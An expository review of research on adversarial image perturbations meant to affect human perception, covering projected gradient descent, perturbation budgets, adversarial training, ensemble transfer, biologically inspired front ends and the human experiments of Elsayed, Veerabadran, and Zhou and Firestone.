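# Adversarial images aimed at people: choosing surrogate models that resemble human vision

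## Perturbations, surrogate models and how effects on people are measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, optimised to alter a model's output. In the textbook example, a pattern too faint to store in an ordinary 8-bit image file is added to a photograph of a panda. A neural network then labels the picture "gibbon", but people still see a panda. For some years most researchers assumed that such perturbations had no effect on human vision, but since 2018 several groups have found perturbations that shift people's answers too. Their experiments differ mainly in the model used to compute the perturbation. Some groups put an imitation of the eye in front of the model, while others trained the model to be less sensitive to small changes or fitted it to brain recordings. It is unclear how much each of these resemblances to human vision adds to the effect on people.

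The choice of model matters because perturbations are computed from the model's gradient. An image classifier is a chain of differentiable operations that turns pixel values into a score for each category. One backward pass through the chain yields the gradient, which gives the rate at which a score would change if each pixel value rose slightly. For a colour image of ordinary size, the gradient contains about 150,000 numbers, which tell an attacker whether to raise or lower each pixel value. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that these methods need the architecture and parameters of the system under attack, which nobody has for a brain. An experimenter also could not test changes to all 150,000 values one by one on a volunteer.

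Transfer is the effect of a perturbation on a system other than the one it was computed on. Perturbations computed on one network often work on networks with a different architecture or different training images, and sometimes on a different kind of algorithm, such as a decision tree. So the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model (some papers say "guide model"), shows the result to people and hopes that it also affects them. Researchers first check transfer between machines by testing the perturbation on a held-out model, which plays no part in computing it.

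### Computing a perturbation

Write the image as a list $x$ of pixel values, the perturbation as a list $\delta$ of the same length, and the model as $f$. The attack needs a loss $L$, usually the cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a given label. It is near zero when that probability is near 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls to 0. An untargeted perturbation only pushes away from the right category $y$:

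$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y)$$

A targeted perturbation pushes towards a category $y'$ that the attacker has chosen:

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y')$$

In both, $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed.

In experiments on people, targeted perturbations are more informative than untargeted ones. Anything that spoils a picture raises the error rate, so an untargeted perturbation may succeed merely by obscuring the object. With a targeted perturbation, the experimenter predicts which wrong answer people will give, and damage alone gives them no particular reason to choose that answer.

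The standard method for both objectives is projected gradient descent. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used it in this form:

1. Start from the unchanged image, with $\delta_0 = 0$.
2. Feed $x + \delta_k$ to the model and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
4. Move $\delta_k$ a small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient.
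5. If the new perturbation exceeds the budget, shrink it back to the nearest one that fits. This is the projection. Then return to step 2.

In one line:

$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_{\epsilon}\big(\delta_k + \eta \, \nabla_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta_k),\, y)\big)$$

For a targeted perturbation, $y'$ replaces $y$ and the plus sign becomes a minus, so the update descends the loss instead of climbing it. Gaziv and colleagues ran from 200 steps for their smallest budgets to 2,000 for their largest.

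When the budget caps each pixel value separately, attackers usually keep only the sign of the gradient. Each step then moves every value up or down by the same amount $\alpha$, and the projection becomes clipping. Elsayed and colleagues moved each value by 2 levels per step on a scale from 0 to 255 and clipped at 32 levels from the original, a limit that a value moving in the same direction at every step reaches after 16 steps. They first compressed the original photographs into the range from 40 to 215 so that the perturbed values would stay within the scale.

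The target has to be a word that participants use. Most of these networks learned from ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 categories, 120 of which are dog breeds. So the experimenters pool the scores of all the breeds and alter the image to make the networks favour "dog".

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the search gets stuck at poor perturbations by restarting it from 100,000 random points around the same image. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their losses were close together, with no outliers. This suggests that when a perturbation has no effect on people, the surrogate model is more likely to be the cause than the search. The images were small (handwritten digits and tiny photographs), so the result may not hold for larger ones.

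### Budgets and how to compare them

Experimenters state the budget in one of two ways, which makes their results hard to compare. An $\ell_\infty$ budget limits the change to any single pixel value. For example, it might allow each red, green or blue value to change by at most 16 levels out of 255. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, usually with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

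A common image size is 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 numbers. If every one of them changes by the same amount $c$, the length is $c\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about $388c$. This gives the conversion

$$\|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; 388 \times \frac{\text{limit in levels}}{255}$$

An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 2 levels thus allows an $\ell_2$ length of at most about 3, while limits of 16 and 32 levels allow at most about 24 and 49. An $\ell_2$ length of 30 spread evenly over the picture changes each value by about 20 levels.

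These figures are upper limits, because a perturbation that doesn't use its whole allowance at every pixel has a smaller length. An $\ell_2$ budget also lets the attacker concentrate the change in a small area, so two perturbations of equal length can look very different. For example, a length of 30 is enough to change 900 values from 0 to 1, which would turn a black patch of about 17 × 17 pixels white and leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

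The conversion also depends on image size. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used pictures of 256 × 256 pixels in most of its experiments. At that size, a limit of 16 levels allows a length of about 28, compared with 24 in the 224-pixel conversion. The conversion gives a common scale that is precise enough to distinguish a budget of 3 from one of 30, but not much smaller differences.

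Gaziv and colleagues put the greatest possible $\ell_2$ distance between two 224-pixel images at about 388 (all black against all white) and the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130. They also estimated that random perturbations up to a length of about 30 leave people's recognition of objects intact. They use 30 as a reference point because, if an optimised perturbation of that length changes people's answers, its direction must be responsible.

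### Adversarial training

A standard model is a network trained on ordinary images only. A robust model has gone through adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues formulated as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $S$ for the set of perturbations within the budget, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the training images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attack from the previous pages, which finds the perturbation of each training image that raises the current network's loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In practice, the training program takes a batch of images, runs a few steps of projected gradient descent on each, and adjusts the parameters so that the network labels the perturbed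 versions correctly. It then has to compute fresh perturbations for the next batch because the network has changed.

Robust networks are only partly resistant to attack. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on small colour photographs still classified only 46 per cent of them correctly under their strongest attack. Training also covers only the perturbations in $S$, so perturbations beyond that budget can still change the network's answers freely. Without such changes, a robust model would be useless as a surrogate because there would be no perturbation to compute on it.

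Using a robust model as the surrogate therefore involves two budgets, one for training the network and one for perturbing the picture. Gaziv and colleagues trained networks at $\ell_2$ budgets of 1, 3 and 10, then used them to compute perturbations of length up to 50. A network trained to withstand changes of length 3 was not guaranteed to be a good guide to changes ten times as long.

### Why several surrogates transfer better than one

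A perturbation computed on a single network exploits whatever moves that network's scores, including quirks that no other system shares. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested how well targeted perturbations of 100 photographs transferred between five ImageNet networks. When the images were computed on one network, the other four gave the target label at most 4 per cent of the time. When they were computed on four networks jointly, the fifth gave the target label for between 11 and 46 per cent of them, depending on which network was held out.

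The joint images were more distorted than the single-network images, with a root-mean-square change of about 30 levels against about 23. But raising the distortion of the single-network images had not made their target labels transfer, so the larger distortion alone cannot explain the gain. Untargeted perturbations transferred much more easily. Even those made with a single network cut the accuracy of the others to between 5 and 39 per cent.

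Their geometric measurements showed that the gradients of different networks at the same image were nearly perpendicular, so a small step in the direction that most quickly raises one network's loss has almost no effect on another's. However, the boundaries around the region where each network gives the right label lined up well. A search over several networks at once has a better chance of reaching these shared boundaries.

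How the networks are combined also matters. Elsayed and colleagues and Veerabadran and colleagues averaged the raw scores before turning them into probabilities, which amounts to taking a geometric mean of the networks' probabilities. Suppose that, in a choice between dog and cat, one network gives the target a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001. The ordinary average is 0.45, but the geometric mean, rescaled so that the two categories sum to 1, is below 0.09. A perturbation that works very well on one network and not at all on the other therefore scores badly, and this steers the search toward perturbations that work on both.

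The theory behind this borrows from statistics, where training a model on more examples makes it fit what they have in common rather than the quirks of a few. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats the perturbation as the thing being fitted and the surrogate models as the examples. It defines the transferability error as the gap between the average loss a perturbation causes over a whole population of models and the loss the best possible perturbation within the budget would cause. The paper's upper bound on this gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of surrogates, and it loosens the more the surrogates depend on one another. On this account, a tenth network of the same family adds less than one of a new kind. In the paper's experiments with small networks, success did rise with the number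 of surrogates. The separate contribution of diversity, measured as disagreement between the networks' predictions, was ten to a hundred times smaller than that of attack strength, so the advice to diversify has weaker support than the advice to add models.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, went from 1 surrogate to 64, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8 levels, and tested the results on seven held-out networks. The rate at which those networks gave the target label followed

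$$\text{success rate} = a \log T + C$$

where $T$ is the number of surrogates, so that every doubling added about the same number of percentage points. A practical snag appeared on the way. With dozens of networks, simple averaging made their gradients cancel until the search stalled, and the gains came only with optimisation methods that look for directions on which the networks agree. Liu and colleagues also observed that the perturbations looked more and more like the target object as $T$ grew. They illustrate this with pictures, not with ratings from participants, but it is suggestive. If what many networks have in common is the visible features of a bird, a perturbation built on the common part may mean something to people as well.

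All of this evidence comes from surrogates and held-out networks that learned from much the same photographs, often with related architectures. Human vision falls outside that group. A hundred networks that share a weakness will all respond to a perturbation that exploits it, even if the perturbation has no effect on people. Adding surrogates removes the quirks of individual networks but not the quirks they share, which is why researchers want a surrogate that resembles human vision.

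### Ways in which a model can resemble human vision

Resemblance to human vision covers several properties, and a model can have one without the others.

The most literal way to make a surrogate model resemble human vision is to imitate the eye at the input stage. A network receives an image that is equally sharp everywhere, whereas the eye resolves fine detail only in about the central 5 degrees of the visual field, and its resolution falls off steadily towards the edge. Detail in the corner of a picture can therefore change a network's output even when a person looking at the middle cannot detect it. To account for this, Elsayed and colleagues put a "retinal layer" in front of their networks, which blurs each part of the image according to its distance from the centre of gaze.

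Surrogate models also differ in architecture. Convolutional networks, whose design was inspired by the visual cortex, apply the same small local filters across the whole image and repeat this over many layers. Self-attention networks, whose design came from language processing, cut the image into patches and let every patch influence every other from the start. Neither kind has many feedback connections, which far outnumber forward connections in the cortex.

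Understanding the prediction of neural responses requires some anatomy. Object recognition in primates depends on the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape* (2015) summarises evidence that neurons in V1 respond to simple oriented line segments, and those at the far end of the chain to whole objects or faces. Responses in IT track the identity of an object and tolerate changes in its position, size, pose and background. The chain also works quickly. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2014) notes that people and macaques recognise objects accurately from presentations shorter than 100 milliseconds, while a single glance lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds.

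To compare a network with this system, researchers show the same images to the network and to an animal or a person, then fit a linear readout that predicts the recorded responses from the network's internal features. The network and its readout together form an encoding model. Researchers consider a network more brain-like if its encoding model predicts responses to new images more accurately, but this doesn't show whether the network and the system would respond alike to images unlike any in the test.

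Models can also be compared with people on behaviour, without electrodes, by checking whether they give the same wrong answers to the same pictures. Veerabadran and colleagues cite earlier studies in which self-attention networks matched human error patterns better than convolutional networks did, even though their design is less brain-like. The self-attention networks also relied more on shape and less on texture, as people do.

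The last property, sensitivity to small changes, is the most relevant here. A standard model can change its answer under a perturbation that people barely notice, which makes it a bad model of human vision in this respect, however well it does on ordinary photographs. Adversarial training reduces this mismatch by training the model on such perturbations. Gaziv and colleagues note that robust models also match neural responses along the ventral stream more closely than standard ones, although nobody trained them to. This helps anyone looking for a surrogate, but makes it harder to tell whether a robust model works as one because of its human-like sensitivity or its match to neural responses.

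### Measuring the effect on people

A network outputs a probability for every category, so even a shift of a tenth of a percentage point is easy to see. Small effects are harder to detect in people, who give one answer at a time and are nearly always right on a clear photograph. The experiments address this difficulty in different ways.

Nearly all of these experiments use forced choice, in which the participant must pick one of a fixed set of answers. A participant who saw nothing and guessed would be right at the chance level, which is 50 per cent with two options and about 11 per cent with nine. Comparisons between results therefore need to account for the number of options. If 60 per cent of answers name the target category, that is 10 points above chance in a two-way task and 49 points above it in a nine-way task. In a two-way task, participants also cannot report other things they might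 have seen. For example, someone who must choose between dog and cat cannot say that the dog now looks like a blur.

Showing pictures briefly and then masking them makes the task harder. Elsayed and colleagues sat participants 61 centimetres from a screen, showed each picture for about 63 milliseconds and followed it immediately with ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each. Under these conditions people make mistakes even on unaltered photographs, so a small influence can show up as a change in the error rate. The short exposure also limits the time for feedback processing, which researchers believe makes the brain work more like a feedforward network. However, results obtained this way may not hold for ordinary viewing. Gaziv and colleagues used a milder procedure, in which each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds without a mask, followed by nine response buttons whose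 order changed on every trial.

Any overlay makes a picture harder to read, so more errors on perturbed pictures do not show that the content of the perturbation matters. The usual control is to flip the perturbation, upside down or left to right, before adding it. The flipped version has the same size and nearly the same statistics, but its pattern no longer fits the objects beneath it, and most of its effect on networks disappears. Elsayed and colleagues added a condition in which neither answer was right, for instance an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" in a block of trials about dogs and cats. Since every answer on such a trial is wrong, the condition measures only whether the wrong answers lean towards the target.

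Veerabadran and colleagues dropped the time limit and had people compare two versions of one photograph that differed only in their perturbations. Participants answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Because the photograph is the same in both versions, it cannot bias the choice, and any consistent departure from 50 per cent must come from the perturbations. This makes the method very sensitive. It also measures something weaker than misidentification, because a person can find one picture of an omelette slightly more cat-like than another without taking either for a cat. It is disputed how far results of either kind amount to fooling anybody.

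Many participants take part online, using different screens and viewing them from different distances and angles. To compensate, Veerabadran and colleagues computed each perturbation over random rotations, rescalings and shifts of the picture, so that its effect on the networks would not depend on one exact alignment.

Online participants also let their attention wander, and a random answer pulls the result towards chance. Veerabadran and colleagues dealt with this by exclusion. Eight of the 104 trials had an obvious answer, such as an unaltered cat beside an unaltered dog, and the session ended for anyone who failed one of them (two in one of the experiments). Gaziv and colleagues instead estimated how often each person lapsed, from ten trials that showed only a blue circle or triangle, and adjusted that person's other answers accordingly. The usual model for such an adjustment assumes that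 a participant guesses blindly on a fraction $\lambda$ of trials with $n$ options, so that

$$p_{\text{observed}} = (1-\lambda)\,p + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

and solves for $p$, the rate that full attention would have given. With nine options and lapses on a tenth of the trials, an observed rate of 55 per cent becomes 60. In a two-way task with the same lapse rate, 52 per cent becomes 52.2. The adjustment moves large effects by several points and small ones hardly at all. It rests on the assumption that people drift off as often over a difficult photograph as over a blue triangle.

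## Matching the eye and attacking many models at once

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues at Google Brain made the first adversarial images designed to fool people. They computed each perturbation on ten networks jointly to avoid relying on the quirks of any one network, and put the retinal layer in front of all ten to exclude detail that the eye cannot resolve.

### Ten related networks

The ten networks used six designs from the Inception and ResNet families of convolutional networks, and all of them had learned from ImageNet. To push a picture towards "dog", the attack first reduced each network's 1,000 raw scores $z_i$ to a single number, the log-odds of a dog:

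$$F_k(\text{dog}) = \log \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{dog}} e^{z_i}}{\sum_{i \notin \text{dog}} e^{z_i}}$$

The upper sum runs over the dog breeds and the lower one over every other label. The attack averaged $F_k$ over the ten networks and searched for the perturbation that raised this average most. Because the lower sum covers all the other labels, the perturbation has to push the networks towards "dog" over everything else, not just over "cat", so making a cat harder to recognise is not enough.

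Elsayed and colleagues kept a perturbed picture for their main test only if all ten networks gave it the target label. They then tried these pictures on two held-out networks. The table shows the percentage of pictures that received the target label for each of the study's three category pairs.

| Held-out network | Cat and dog | Spider and snake | Broccoli and cabbage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet V2 50 | 87 | 85 | 57 |
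| Inception V3, adversarially trained | 89 | 87 | 74 |

With the perturbation flipped upside down before they added it, the figure never rose above 1.5 per cent.

This is strong transfer, but the held-out networks were very similar to the ones under attack. The ensemble already contained another ResNet V2 50 and two copies of Inception V3. The table therefore mainly measures transfer between networks with the same design but different training, which is a much smaller step than transfer from a network to a person.

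### The retinal layer

The retinal layer works out how much to blur each pixel as follows:

1. Take the pixel's distance $\|c\|$ from the centre of the picture and the viewer's distance $d$ from the screen, and compute the angle between the pixel and the centre of gaze: $\theta = \tan^{-1}(\|c\|/d)$.
2. Estimate the smallest separation the eye can resolve at that angle: $r = \min(\alpha\theta, \beta)$. It grows in proportion to the angle until it reaches a ceiling. The acuity data behind this step come from macaques.
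3. Convert $r$ from an angle to a number of pixels on the screen. This includes a factor of $1+\tan^2\theta$, because one degree covers more of a flat screen towards the edges.
4. Set the finest pattern that may pass at that pixel: $f = \pi / r_{\text{pixel}}$. A wave at this frequency has a half-length of exactly $r_{\text{pixel}}$.
5. Make several blurred copies of the whole picture, each with a different cutoff, and mix them at every pixel to match its own $f$.

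In the experiment, the picture filled 14.2 degrees of a participant's visual field, which put its edges about 7 degrees and its corners about 10 degrees from the centre of gaze. The flat-screen factor adds only about 3 per cent even in the corners, so the blur is nearly proportional to the distance from the centre until it reaches its maximum.

All of these operations are differentiable, so the gradient can pass back through the layer to the pixels. The layer blurs the gradient as well as the image. Far from the centre, neighbouring pixels receive almost the same gradient, so the attack pushes them in the same direction. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so the outer parts of the picture still change by the full step, but in coarse patches instead of fine grain.

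The layer is designed for a viewer looking at the middle of the picture. A cross on the screen directed participants' gaze there before each trial, and the picture disappeared before they had time to look elsewhere.

All ten networks had the layer in front of them during the attack, but only five had been trained with it, all by Elsayed and colleagues. The other five, which included publicly available networks trained on sharp pictures, had no chance to learn features that survive the blur. Four of the designs appear in the ensemble twice, once trained with the layer and once without. Training with the layer also did not make a network more robust. With flipped perturbations, the ordinary copy of Inception V3 still classified between 89 and 97 per cent of the pictures correctly, depending on the pair of categories, while the copy trained with the layer classified between 74 and 86 per cent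 correctly.

At best, the layer keeps the attack from relying on detail that people could not see. It does not model how people recognise a dog.

### What 38 people saw

The participants worked at the same institution as some of the researchers but had no part in their projects. Each session used one pair of categories, and participants pressed one of two buttons after every picture. The pictures appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions. Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials. The researchers removed photographs whose colour or brightness revealed the category. For example, they removed photographs of pets on large green lawns because nearly all of those pets were dogs.

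The perturbations were strong. For a 256 × 256 pixel image, the limit of 32 levels allows an $\ell_2$ norm of up to about 56. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people tolerate random perturbations up to just over half that norm, so a perturbation this large might cause errors through its strength alone.

Flipping the perturbations controls for their strength, but people could still make more errors with the upright ones because those do more damage to the object's features. For example, an upright perturbation can run exactly along the outline of a dog's muzzle and break it up, while the flipped version misses the muzzle.

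This is why the "false" condition, in which both answers are wrong, matters most. A picture of an aeroplane contains no dog or cat to damage, so hiding parts of it gives no obvious reason to press one button over the other. The researchers pushed equal numbers of pictures toward each answer, so a general preference for "dog" could not produce the effect either. However, they relaxed their standards for these pictures, raising the limit to 40 levels and accepting a perturbation if it worked on seven of the ten networks.

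In the false condition, people chose the target category significantly more than half the time for all three pairs. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes, weaker for cats and dogs, and weakest for broccoli and cabbage, which were also the hardest pair for the held-out networks. People answered faster for pairs with a stronger effect, as one would expect if the perturbation made them more confident. Elsayed and colleagues report a correlation of −1 between response time and effect across the pairs, but it is based on only three points. They observed the same tendency within the pairs.

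When the right answer was available, people were less accurate with upright perturbations than with flipped ones. The difference was clear for pets and for vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). Surprisingly, spiders and snakes gave the weakest evidence here despite showing the strongest effect in the false condition, possibly because that pair had the fewest participants (24, compared with 35 for pets and 32 for vegetables).

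People also tended to respond more slowly to the upright perturbations when the correct answer was one of the choices, though only two of the comparisons were statistically significant. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that features of the true category were competing with features of the target.

### How large the effect was

Veerabadran and colleagues, a group that includes most of the 2018 team, reported the same experiment again in 2023 as their Experiment 1. This report adds effect sizes but is not a replication. Averaged over the three pairs, the error rate was higher with upright than with flipped perturbations, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was 4 to 9 percentage points. The interval is probably somewhat too narrow, because the participant counts for the three pairs add up to 91, which means many of the 38 people were counted two or three times.

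Turning the perturbation the right way up raised the share of pictures that the held-out networks assigned to the target by between 57 and 88 percentage points. The same change raised people's error rate by only a few points, even when they had 63 milliseconds to look.

The individual examples the researchers chose are more striking. All seven people who briefly saw one perturbed dog called it a cat, compared with two of seven for the unaltered photograph and one of six for the flipped version. Four of six people took a perturbed spider for a snake, but when the researchers emailed the spider to 13 participants after the experiment, none called it a snake. In a September 2018 talk on the work, Elsayed concluded that the transfer "mostly vanishes" when people have a long time to look. The group found exceptions, including a cat that still resembled a dog on long viewing, although its whiskers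 and the original outline of its head remained visible.

### Whether the perturbations only hid parts of the picture

Veerabadran and colleagues raised the objection to their own experiment that a large perturbation might cover the parts of a picture that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the flipped version would not cover the same parts. Elsayed and colleagues had already seen changes of this kind in their own images. Their attack often broke up the edges of objects. It also sharpened other edges, altered textures and exploited dark areas, where a small change in pixel value looks larger.

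In a follow-up experiment, fifty people recruited online sorted cats from dogs with no time limit. They were wrong on 13.5 per cent of the pictures with upright perturbations and 8.9 per cent of those with flipped ones. Most people recognised most of the animals, which fits the email survey. But the gap of 4.6 percentage points lies within the range estimated for the brief presentations, so unlimited viewing had not removed it.

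Veerabadran and colleagues took this as a sign that hidden image regions might explain part of the original effect. If a perturbation has covered a dog's muzzle, looking longer won't reveal it. But the result doesn't establish that explanation, because a convincing patch of cat-like fur would also still be there after several seconds, and participants with only two buttons couldn't report which of these happened. The comparison across time limits is also loose, because the follow-up had different participants, who worked on their own screens.

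The false condition remains the best evidence from 2018 that the perturbations pushed people towards a chosen category. The same group later tested for this effect with perturbations of 2 to 16 levels and no time limit.

### Whether the ensemble or the retinal layer mattered

The 2018 experiment cannot show whether the retinal layer or the use of ten networks contributed to the effect, because every participant saw perturbations made with both. Nobody saw perturbations made with one network, or with ten networks and no retinal layer, for comparison.

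In the 2018 paper, the main sign that a larger ensemble works better on people is how a single cat photograph looked after the researchers perturbed it towards "dog" using different numbers of networks. When they attacked one network, both held-out networks still labelled the picture "cat". With five, one of the two switched to "dog", and with ten, both did. Elsayed and colleagues also thought the cat looked more dog-like as the number of networks grew. The labels agree with what is known about transfer between machines, but the judgement about appearance came from people who knew which animal they were supposed to see. The group also acknowledged that a more dog-like picture might simply be closer to a real picture of a dog.

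The retinal layer was meant to account for the eye's limited resolution, but later evidence about it is unfavourable. Veerabadran and colleagues used the layer again in their later experiments, but they write in their methods that it "was not essential" and that they could not detect a reliably strong increase in its effect on people. That sentence is the only assessment of the layer based on human responses.

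The layer might have done more under the original conditions for two reasons. In the later experiments, people could look wherever they wanted, so they were often looking at the part of the picture that the layer blurred most. The researchers also computed the perturbations for those experiments over random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. These transformations usually remove fine detail from a perturbation, so the layer may have had little left to remove. A fair test would compare perturbations made with and without the layer while people kept their eyes on the centre.

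Evidence for the ensemble is also indirect. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) studies model metamers, which are images made to produce the same activations in a network as a natural photograph, whatever they look like to people. Metamers made from the late layers of a single network are typically unrecognisable. The researchers instead optimised one image for several networks, switching between them every few steps, and obtained natural-looking images with recognisable objects. They explain that each network ignores some differences that affect other networks, so an image optimised for all of them cannot differ from the photograph in ways that only one network ignores.

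The same reasoning motivated the attack on ten networks. The metamers make it more plausible but do not show that it works for adversarial perturbations. A metamer has the same content as the photograph it imitates, and its pixels can change by any amount, whereas an adversarial perturbation has to work against the object already in the picture with only small changes. Measuring how much the ensemble adds would require showing people perturbations made with one, five and ten networks under the same limit on pixel changes.

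### Front ends with more biology

A blur captures only one property of the eye, so its weak results do not rule out a more faithful model. Other researchers have since put detailed models of early vision in front of networks. They wanted to make the networks harder to attack, which is a different goal from building a surrogate whose perturbations also work on people.

The difference is clear in a model of the retina by Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*. Gap junctions are direct electrical connections between neighbouring cells. The model has one light-sensitive cell per pixel, whose voltage $V_i$ follows

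$$c_m \frac{dV_i}{dt} = -g_L (V_i - E_L) + \sum_j g_{\text{gap}} (V_j - V_i) + I_i$$

Here $I_i$ is the current that the pixel's brightness produces. The first term on the right pulls the cell back towards its resting voltage $E_L$, and the sum pulls it towards the voltages of its neighbours, which smooths out values that differ sharply from those around them. The program simulates 300 milliseconds of this activity and passes each cell's peak voltage to an ordinary convolutional network.

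Yue and colleagues tested the model on greyscale pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. Under projected gradient descent, three networks with the retinal filter still classified between 44 and 68 per cent of the pictures correctly, compared with about 10 per cent for simple defences such as JPEG compression. But this attack did not send gradients through the filter. When the researchers rewrote the filter as a differentiable network and attacked through it, the gain in robustness disappeared, so the filter had probably been masking the gradient.

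They argue that the visual system may still benefit from such a filter because the cortex sends no signals back to the retina. But an attacker can run the gradient through a model of the retina whether or not the brain has a pathway from cortex to retina. They also observed that the perturbation computed through the filter looked much like one computed on an unprotected network, which matters more for choosing a surrogate. If the filter barely changes the perturbation, there is little reason to expect it to change the effect on people.

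A model of the next stage of vision has held up better. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) compared 30 networks with recordings from 102 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaques. The better a network's features predicted the neurons' responses, the more accurate it remained under very small adversarial perturbations (r = 0.85). The correlation was still 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks.

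They then built VOneNet, a network whose first stage is a fixed model of V1. This stage has three parts:

- a bank of filters that respond to stripes of particular orientations and widths, drawn at random from the distributions that physiologists have measured in V1;
- two kinds of response to those filters, corresponding to V1's simple cells, which depend on exactly where a stripe falls, and its complex cells, which do so much less;
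- random noise whose variance equals the strength of the response, as in real neurons.

Only the later stages of a VOneNet learn from ImageNet. On a benchmark that combined adversarial perturbations with ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise, VOneNets outperformed the networks they were built from by 18 per cent.

Because the noise makes the gradient unreliable, Dapello and colleagues averaged ten samples of the gradient at every step of the attack. In the reviews published with the NeurIPS 2020 paper, two of the four reviewers doubted that this was enough, since many earlier defences had only made the gradient harder to find. The researchers found that much of the robustness remained when they switched the noise off only during the attack. They also reduced the network's accuracy to zero by raising the perturbation budget. An attack can therefore find effective perturbations on a VOneNet,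 so the network could in principle serve as a surrogate.

Its record as a defence is little evidence of how well it would do in that role. Dapello and colleagues compared robustness to perturbations that changed each pixel value by at most one level, whereas Elsayed and colleagues used a limit of 32 levels on people. Dapello and colleagues, like Yue and colleagues, tested their perturbations only on networks. One of the NeurIPS reviewers cited the 2018 experiment and asked for a discussion of whether people really are robust to such attacks.

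*Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) put a model of pre-cortical processing in front of the V1 stage, again to make networks more robust. But the V1 recordings suggest that a network can learn to resemble early vision without a built-in model of it. VOneNet's first stage explained 37.5 per cent of the variance in the neurons' responses, more than any standard network in the comparison, though the adversarially trained networks, which had no such stage, did about equally well.

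## Whether people agree with machine labels on adversarial images

Researchers can attribute an effect on people to a model of the eye only if ordinary networks do not produce the same effect without it. The best-known evidence about ordinary networks comes from *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019). Zhou and Firestone collected adversarial images that other researchers had made to fool standard networks, without considering human vision, and asked people to guess the machine's label. People chose that label more often than chance in all eight experiments. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and ran five experiments of their own. They concluded that the agreement was weak and depended heavily on which pictures and answer options the experimenters had chosen.

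### Guessing the machine's label

Five of the eight experiments used "fooling images", which are patterns that contain no object but that a network labels with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune made them in 2015 with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly changes a picture at random and keeps the changes that raise the network's score for the target label. One version produces regular shapes, such as rows of red stitches for "baseball". The other sets each pixel separately and produces something like television static. Unlike the perturbations discussed so far, these patterns don't start from a photograph and have no budget. The three researchers called them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" but had not tested this on people.

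Zhou and Firestone recruited about 200 people online for each experiment, except one that had 400. In most of the experiments, participants heard about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, and had to guess its answer. For example, the network AlexNet labelled a round golden blob "bagel". One group chose between "bagel" and a random label from the other 47 patterns in the set. Another group chose between "bagel" and the network's second choice, "pretzel". Two more groups chose from all 48 labels, and one of these was asked "What is this?" with no mention of a machine.

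The remaining experiments used other kinds of image:

- eight static patterns, from which participants picked the one that best matched a label such as "robin", with photographs of robins for reference;
- 100 handwritten digits, altered so that a network misread them, for which participants had to name a digit other than the original one;
- 22 photographs with a visible perturbation confined to one corner, which turned a daisy into a "jaguar" for the network;
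- 106 computer-rendered objects with an altered surface, such as an orange that the network called a power drill.

Zhou and Firestone inferred that people and networks share at least some of the image features that they use, or can use, to label a picture. They considered their test harder than the ensemble attack of Elsayed and colleagues, because these networks had no model of the retina in front of them. They made an exception for very faint perturbations and doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the famous panda picture, even in a forced choice.

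### How much agreement there was

Their main statistic was the share of people who matched the machine more often than chance. With 48 labels and 48 trials, a guesser gets one match on average, so anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing with the machine, as did half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues worked out how blindfolded participants would score on this measure. If $X$ is the number of matches in 48 random guesses, then

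$$P(X \ge 2) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(X = 1) \approx 0.264 + 0.186 = 0.45$$

45 per cent of blindfolded people would appear to agree with the network. The observed figure, 88 per cent, is much higher, but it doesn't measure how often people agreed. The average participant matched the network on 4.9 of the 48 images, and none of the 335 people in the two groups with 48 labels matched it on half of them.

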